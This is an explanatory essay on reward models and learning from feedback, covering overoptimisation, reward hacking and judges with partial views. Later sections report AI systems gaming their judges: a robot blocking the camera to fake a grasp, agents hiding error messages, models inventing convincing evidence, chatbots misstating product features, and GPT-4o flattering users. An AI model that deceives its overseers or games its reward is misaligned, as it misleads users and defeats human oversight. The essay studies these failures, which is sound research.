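Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and m is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. m is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight, so the gap grows with n for any judge whose scores correlate positively with quality. The gap also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality, and if all eight stories are equally good, there is no gap even for a perfect judge.

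This definition applies to people as well as models. A writer could draft eight stories and pick one, and readers could compare it with the others. But writing eight stories might take a person weeks and a model less than a minute, which is presumably one reason researchers have tested models instead.

### Why a separate reward model still helps

Swamy and colleagues used the gap to explain why training a policy on a separate reward model usually works better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. This is puzzling because both methods learn about people's preferences from the same comparisons, so in theory the extra step can only lose information.

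Their proof that the two routes end at the same policy under ideal conditions starts from the scores that any policy gives to responses, namely the logs of their probabilities. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the scores that some policy could give, and no others. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \log \hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt and the policy on the right is the one that direct fitting would have found. Now train a policy to maximise this reward plus a bonus for varied responses. As with the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e to the power of its reward, and

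$$e^{\log \hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} = \hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$$

so reinforcement learning arrives at the policy that direct fitting had already found. A second theorem covers DPO and training with a KL penalty, provided that the policy network can represent the best policy. Both theorems hold for any number of comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues then compared the two routes on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same human comparisons, and the reward model had just one extra layer. On the direct route, DPO trained the policy on those comparisons. On the other route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. Both routes used DPO with the same settings, so they differed only in the data.

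Training with the reward model still worked better, with a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher when GPT-4o stood in for human judges. The difference was about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the human comparisons. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons by DPO. A second round of DPO on those comparisons did not have the same effect.

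Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations that other researchers had proposed. One is that new summaries are useful because they resemble what the policy currently writes. But the labels on those summaries come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so it is unclear what new information they could give the policy. Another is that DPO is worse at keeping the policy close to its starting point. That may contribute, but both routes had the same penalty in these experiments, and in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO had not eliminated the difference.

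Redundant examples might also make it easier to find a good policy, just as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the amount of data that the reward model labelled, but the win rate barely changed. They also tested whether reward models benefit more from varied data by using a narrow set of comparisons, with summaries from a single model and GPT-4o as the judge. The reward model still improved the DPO policy.

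The remaining proposed explanation was that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text. In best-of-n tests, choosing summaries with a reward model did give better results than choosing them with the scores implied by DPO. But the reward models were also more accurate on new comparisons of the kind they were trained on, which left open why a reward model learns more than a policy from the same data.

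### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a simple reward function takes fewer examples to learn than the policy it implies. In their maze example, a network can learn what counts as success from some routes that reach the exit without going through a wall, each preferred to anything else, whereas learning the policy directly requires examples that settle which way to turn at every square. Once the network has learned the reward, reinforcement learning can use it to work out the turns, which takes computing time but no more human labels.

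DPO's log ratios also act as rewards, but they must be built from a value for each token that already accounts for what comes later. Computing these values from a reward requires reinforcement learning, while a simple formula turns them into a policy. So learning the values amounts to learning the policy and is just as hard.

This is compatible with the theorems, which treat all functions a network can represent as equally easy to find. But real networks tend to find simple functions first, so the reward-model route searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

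The main evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them comes from small reward models. In best-of-n tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This is consistent with judging being simpler, but mistakes in the human comparisons could also have limited all the reward models equally.

The explanation also predicts that a reward model should stop helping when judging is as complicated as producing. To test this, the researchers first asked for summaries of only two words, which require almost no planning. Using a reward model improved results by about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the usual standard with ROUGE-L, a formula that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Predicting this score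 requires information about the reference summaries, and a network with that information could simply write them out. The reward model brought no improvement here, but more DPO training brought a small one, so the policy had not already reached its limit.

Both tests are better evidence than the small reward models because the explanation could have failed them. But changing the task can also change other things. For example, one two-word summary can't be much better than another, so there may have been little room for improvement. Swamy and colleagues also predict that the advantage of a reward model disappears with enough comparisons, but they found no sign of this and suspect the dataset was far too small. They claim only that this explanation has the least evidence against it.

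The experiments measured how easily networks learn from judgements, although people supplied the original comparisons. The results support the premise that a reward model can learn to predict people's judgements from a practical number of examples, but they don't show that people find summaries easier to judge than to write.

### Stories that a model judges for itself

Motwani and colleagues measured the gap on short stories. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, each wrote n stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories against single stories. The chosen stories won more than half of the time even when n was 2. Their win rate rose with n and was higher for the larger model at every n.

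The rise with n is weak evidence, because the formula above predicts it for any judge that does better than chance. The difference between the models is more interesting, but it could mean either that the larger model was a better judge or that its stories varied more in quality. Since GPT-5.2's judgements were the standard, the test shows only that the small models' choices agreed with those of a stronger model, and the models may share preferences that human readers don't have.

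Motwani and colleagues next tried to use the gap to improve the model's writing. They trained one copy of the model and used a frozen copy of the original as the judge. The copy in training writes eight stories for a prompt, and the judge compares each pair on one criterion, such as the plot. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every 100 training steps, the method adds another criterion from a written list, or *rubric*. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

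Suppose the method has reached its third criterion, and a story beats six of the other seven on that criterion, three on the first and four on the second. Its reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.68$$

A version of GRPO then makes stories with above-average rewards more likely.

The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before the model exploits the old one too far. With the full method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training on a fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred.

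A comparison of four versions on a 4-billion-parameter model tested which parts mattered. The table gives each version's win rate against the original model on FictionBench, judged by GPT-5.2, and its gain on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

| Judge's verdicts | Criteria | Fiction: win rate | Health: gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All at once | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
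| Comparisons | All at once | 69.6% | – |
| Comparisons | Added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For fiction, most of the improvement came from using comparisons. For health, adding the criteria gradually made a large difference even with scores. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score health criteria consistently because they are concrete (for example, whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects). The benefit of adding criteria gradually is less certain for fiction. When the researchers shuffled the criteria, all three random orders did at least as well as the original on FictionBench, but on another writing test two won less often than comparisons with all the criteria at once.

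Three professional annotators judged the final stories, each making 500 comparisons between the trained model's stories and the original model's. They preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had favoured the trained model 70.5% of the time independently of the others, all three would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were evidently responding to real differences between the stories.

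This is the best evidence here that a model's own judgements can improve its work by human standards. The training used no human labels, but it still drew on human judgement, because researchers wrote the rubric and the original model had already learned to follow instructions, which usually involves human feedback. The trained model also remained a weaker writer than larger models, although its win rate against the untrained 14-billion-parameter model rose from 1.8% to 27.9%.

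### Recognising facts and naming Minecraft builds

The gap may have different causes in different tasks. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three types. A *computational* gap exists when solving a problem takes more work than checking the solution, as with a sudoku. An *aesthetic* gap exists when someone can recognise great prose but not write it. A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it.

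People, too, can sometimes recognize facts they can't recall. Someone who can't remember a name, for example, may pick it out of a list at once. Psychologists have studied the difference between recall and recognition for decades, and in some theories the two rely on partly different mental processes.

Davidson and colleagues studied this gap by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". They trained each model on differently worded statements of these facts, then tested whether it could name the cure, accept the right cure when asked about it, and reject a wrong one. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could recognise an answer at well above chance but almost never produce it.

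When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon lost much of their ability to produce the earlier answers but remained better at recognising them. When training instead corrected a fact by giving a new cure for the same disease, the models named the new cure but accepted both cures as correct. The new training sentences had not ruled out the old one. A model can therefore be better at judging than at producing and still approve outdated answers.

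The researchers also tested commercial models on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Comparing 84% with 50% overstates the gap, because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. A model that knew 68% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would also average 84%, but 68% is still clearly higher than 50%.

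In *GUESSBENCH* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the gap seems to be reversed, with the model better at producing than at judging. The benchmark comes from a Minecraft game in which one player builds something, such as a caterpillar, and the others guess what it is. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the answers to 100 of these puzzles and asked it to picture each one as a Minecraft build. They counted 80% of the pictures as successful, meaning they showed the right thing and looked like something a player could have built. When the model had to name the players' builds, with some letters of the answer as a hint, it was right only 40% of the time.

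But naming a build is a different task from judging one. The model could draw a very typical caterpillar, whereas to name a player's build it had to find the exact word for something that was often rough or unusual. A closer test of judging would be to show the model two caterpillars and ask which is better. The result still suggests that a model may be able to produce examples of something without reliably recognising other people's versions of it.

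In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues told the model that it was wrong about each of 100 builds it had named correctly. It kept its correct answer only once, and GPT-4o did so six times.

Models that are better judges also tend to be better producers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and by how well they judged other models' responses, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for both. The rank correlation between the two was 0.84 on one set of prompts and 0.97 on a harder set. These figures depend on excluding more than half of the comparisons, those in which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two responses were shown in the opposite order. The high correlation suggests that a model that struggles to produce good work in some field may also be a poor judge of it, but it doesn't show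 whether any one model is better at judging or at producing.

### Judging research proposals

Leike hopes that people and AI systems can judge alignment research more easily than they can do it. That hope depends on judging proposals that nobody has tried yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such proposals as well as experts can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Four experienced researchers independently scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

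Preferences from one pair of researchers initially matched those from the other pair only 53% of the time. After discussions within each pair, they matched 68% of the time, counting only preferences the researchers were strongly confident in. The two pairs had not talked to each other, so the increase can't be explained only by researchers giving way to their partners. Some of the early disagreement arose simply because someone had misread a proposal.

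For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs. The estimate may be a little low, because different people often scored the two proposals in a pair, and people use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs had such scores.

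The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

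Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but they were apparently not as strong at choosing between proposals. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. If a model chooses no better than chance, best-of-n selection gains nothing, however many proposals the model writes.

The models might do better with more effort. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used very little text to reason and could not search the web. The reader doubted that either the researchers or the model had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The human figure also applies only to pairs on which the experts saw a clear difference, so they would presumably agree less about a typical pair. Their agreement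 also doesn't show that they are right, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work.

Tests that use later events as the standard don't rely on experts' opinions, but they have other problems. *TastyBench* reports that models were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, but it also suggests that citations are a poor measure of a project's value.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well models produce research ideas. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, which the benchmark compared with papers that researchers published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose similar problems and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings, experts placed the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The comparison may favour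 people because their papers describe work that had gone well enough to publish.

The results of *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* can't be combined into a measure of the gap, because they use different proposals and standards. Both suggest that models lag behind experts, one in judging proposals and the other in writing them. The pattern in the experts' ratings is also a concern for anyone who trains a model on verdicts about its proposals. Good presentation is easy to see, but it may take an expert to notice poor prospects, so a less careful judge could reward the presentation.

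## Errors of the reward model and errors of the judge

Training can reward bad work because the reward model mispredicts the judge, or because the judge is wrong about the outcome. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of misprediction, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A human judge would presumably mark down needless apologies. But a judge could also be persuaded by a confident tone to approve a wrong date, and a reward model that correctly predicted this approval would give the wrong date a high score.

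The total error in a score is the sum of the two errors:

$$\hat{r} - r^* = (\hat{r} - r_J) + (r_J - r^*)$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, r_J is the judge's evaluation, and r* is the true quality. Collecting more judgements reduces the difference between r̂ and r_J, but not the difference between r_J and r*.

Engineers can often tell whether the error is the reward model's or the judge's by showing the judge the outputs that the reward model scores highest. If the judge dislikes them, the reward model has mispredicted the judge's ratings. If the judge likes them, they may still be bad, but finding that out takes someone with more time, information or expertise than the judge.

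### How far to optimise against a reward model

*Overoptimisation* means training so hard on a reward model that its score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold model's score.

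They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n selection, this has a simple formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Every response the policy might write can be placed on a scale from 0, for the lowest score, to 1, for the highest, so that a single response is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n responses lands at point u with density n times u to the power n − 1, because the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the best of 16 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000.

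With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score starts at zero for the original policy. α describes how quickly it rises at first, and β how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses. The gain falls to zero when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

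Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data raised the gold score a lot, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

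Random errors in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points better than average. Optimisation then improves quality by less than it raises the score, but a response with a higher score still tends to be better. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. The policy then writes ever longer answers, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

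KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. When they plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

### What work since 2025 has added

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. This leads to a ceiling on the true gain:

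$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

σ is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.5. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising once K passes 5.3 nats, and any optimisation beyond that risks exploiting the reward model's errors. So the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

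To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each reward model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two could barely be distinguished in that experiment, though the square root fit better for larger reward models when the labels contained no noise.

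The good fit is weaker support for the explanation behind it. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data set. But the reward models in the experiment scored answers to prompts they had never seen, so they must have generalised. Aouad and colleagues have also not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training a policy.

True quality doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing responses by its scores can do no harm. The paper also summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which quality keeps improving, declines from the start, or declines and then improves.

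In recent training methods, the training score can still keep rising after true quality starts to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards based on written criteria. True quality, measured on a different set of health questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The training score kept climbing to 72%, but by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240.

### When a new agent learns from an old reward model

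Researchers usually assess a reward model by the policy that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a harder test, in which they froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent from scratch with it. A program supplied the comparisons used to train the reward model, so the true reward was known.

In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how much it trained between rounds of comparisons. More training improved the original policy but made the new agents worse.

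This is probably because a policy that trains longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of the clips for comparison show good running. The reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but it learns little about stumbling, where a new agent has to start, or about how to get from stumbling to running.

Another task had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earned its reward by staying in one of them. The original policy rarely entered the other room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the reward model's scores there, and some were higher than any in the correct room. Some new agents did much better than the original policy, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the falsely high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original policy.

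These tasks are simple, and training the original policy for longer did not make the problem significantly worse in the small grid worlds. Still, the results weaken the case for one advantage that Leike and colleagues claimed for reward modelling, which is that a stronger learning algorithm can be swapped in. A reward model that fails this test may have guided one policy successfully without learning the goal.

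### Remedies for a mispredicting reward model

The most direct remedy is to collect new judgements on what the policy does now, which is also what the endlessly rallying Pong agent lacked. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the gold score becomes

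$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Using k rounds instead of one adds β times d times log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and so did the gains. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from a later point often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with an updated reward model.

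New labels alone may not be enough if engineers want to use a reward model to train other agents. The HalfCheetah results suggest that they should also keep comparisons of poor and middling behaviour, because a new agent will behave in those ways while it learns.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near familiar text, but it doesn't depend on whether a response deserves its high score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, it raised the reward model's score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

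An ensemble can help because several reward models are less likely to share an accidental mistake than one model is to make it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supported this idea using labels from a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human labels, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't prevent several of the ways real policies exploited the reward.

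*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results. If the reward models' errors cancel out on average, the loss from following the ensemble shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so quadrupling that number halves the loss. If the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the one that is optimal under the biased reward.

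Models that evaluate each other's mathematics seem to share such biases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a policy's solutions to grade-school problems. The policy improved at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the judges' combined score kept rising. The paper compares combining the scores to polling people, which reduces noise but not a shared bias.

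### A hand in front of the camera

The best-known case of a mistaken judge comes from the same project as the backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. The people watching the clips approved because the robot appeared to be grasping the object.

Suppose judges prefer this fake grasp to an honest near miss 70% of the time. The measured share has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points after 100 comparisons and 0.46 points after 10,000. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% preference implies that the fake grasp's reward is about 0.85 higher. With more labels, the reward model learns this difference more reliably, even though the ranking is wrong.

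If a judge sometimes presses the wrong key, those slips don't consistently favour either kind of behaviour, so their effect averages out with enough labels. But the fake grasp fooled people in the same direction each time, and more labels don't remove that kind of error. A more accurate reward model may even make it more harmful, because engineers can then optimise harder before the reward model's own errors become a problem.

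The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The fix depended on someone noticing the trick.

### Judges who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training teaches when the judge's view is incomplete. In their theory, the judge sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt has the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training treats these preferences as if the judge had seen everything, so it learns the apparent return:

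$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, R(\tau')$$

Here o(τ) is what the judge sees of trajectory τ, and B is the probability the judge gives to each trajectory τ′ that could have produced that observation. Under this formula, a trajectory's value depends on how good it looks to the judge, even if the judge reasons sensibly from what they see.

In their main example, an agent installs software and a person reads the log afterwards. The agent can skip a difficult package, try to install it normally, or try to install it with a setting that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user will waste time finding it. If installation succeeds half the time, the true average value is 1 for the normal attempt and 0.5 for the attempt with hidden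 errors.

The judge can't tell from an empty log whether the agent skipped the package or hid a failure. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, the empty log looks worth −1. Successes look the same with either setting, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.5 on average, and the normal attempt only 1. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, the normal attempt would look better only if the judge believed that more than 80% of empty logs came from hidden failures.

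Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than the best policy because it makes the judge overestimate it more. A suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*. If the judge takes a lack of log output as a sign of laziness, the agent may print pages of unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends an hour-long meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

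They prove that at least one of these faults appears whenever training on partial views fails to produce the best policy, provided that the same events always look the same to the judge. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so a shortage of labels does not cause the problem. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, because that method learns from the same answers.

Engineers might correct for the judge's limited view if they knew what the judge believed. In small simulations, this correction led to the best policy in three of four cases in which ordinary training had failed. But the correction isn't always possible. In the installation example, a successful attempt looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the judge's answers can't show whether the user values the two cases differently. Even a correct model of the judge may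 then leave the agent with a reason to hide errors.

The judges in these simulations were programs with known beliefs. A person's beliefs about a log with thousands of lines would be much harder to specify and would differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements based on partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few from people who see everything, which are harder to collect.

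### Answers that convince people

It is harder to establish whether training on feedback makes language models better at fooling people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after such training on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes per question to judge whether the model's answer was correct. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

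The three experiments used different rewards in training. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, there was too little human feedback to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

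People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. People also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
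| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues write the rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 60% in both cases.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so judges relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of these tests. Judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

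Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training program cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given the passage. Neither the policy nor its reward could depend much on whether an answer was right, so training could mainly improve how convincing the answers sounded.

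Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model, letting it reason before answering, and giving both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the clear pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They reran only this experiment and did not repeat the tests with people.

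*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent judges who have no time to check a long source, and that many companies also shorten long inputs. Studying such judges is reasonable, but the original paper should have explained this choice. Withholding the passage makes the reading experiment a test of training with a judge who hasn't read it, and much weaker evidence about ordinary training.

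The human results are still informative because the people had the passage, even if they couldn't read all of it in three minutes, and arguments that had developed without any check against it fooled them too. The programming result has held up better. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar flaws explained most of the effect.

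### Rating advice after seeing what it leads to

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the advice can influence that prediction. For example, a shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences so that training doesn't have to wait for the real ones.

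In their main experiment, each customer has a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and a choice of three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features and prices, but the customer can't see the features. Training works as follows:

1. The customer asks the chatbot about the products and gets a response.
2. The customer buys one of the three products or none.
3. A *world model*, a model that predicts events, simulates the outcome. The customer may learn, for example, that the television has no 8K screen.
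4. The judge compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out.
5. The chatbot trains on these comparisons, either with a reward model and PPO or directly with DPO.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step, so the judge compares the conversations without knowing the outcome. In both versions, the language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the judge and the world model. No person gave feedback during training.

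Liang and colleagues measured how much the customer really gained. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 television would have met the requirement scores 0.8. With ordinary training, satisfaction rose steadily while this true utility fell below zero, but both rose when training used simulated outcomes.

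Two hundred real people then tried one of two finished chatbots, with half using each. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
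| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them. Collecting more of these ratings would only have measured the small difference in satisfaction more precisely. Participants chose from fixed questions and read prepared responses, so the study is closer to a test of honest product information than of open-ended advice.

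Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even with an inaccurate world model. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the judge with false hopes. But the world model's mistakes can still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If the world model wrongly predicts that an investment fund will do well, the chatbot will learn to recommend that fund. The shop is an easy case because somebody can look up whether a television has an 8K screen.

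*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later studied the language of chatbots trained on immediate ratings in the same kind of marketplace. More than 80% of their responses received the top rating. The chatbots also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

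The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company calls this an early assessment and says several changes may have contributed, including better use of the model's memory of each user. So the case doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed to the flattery.

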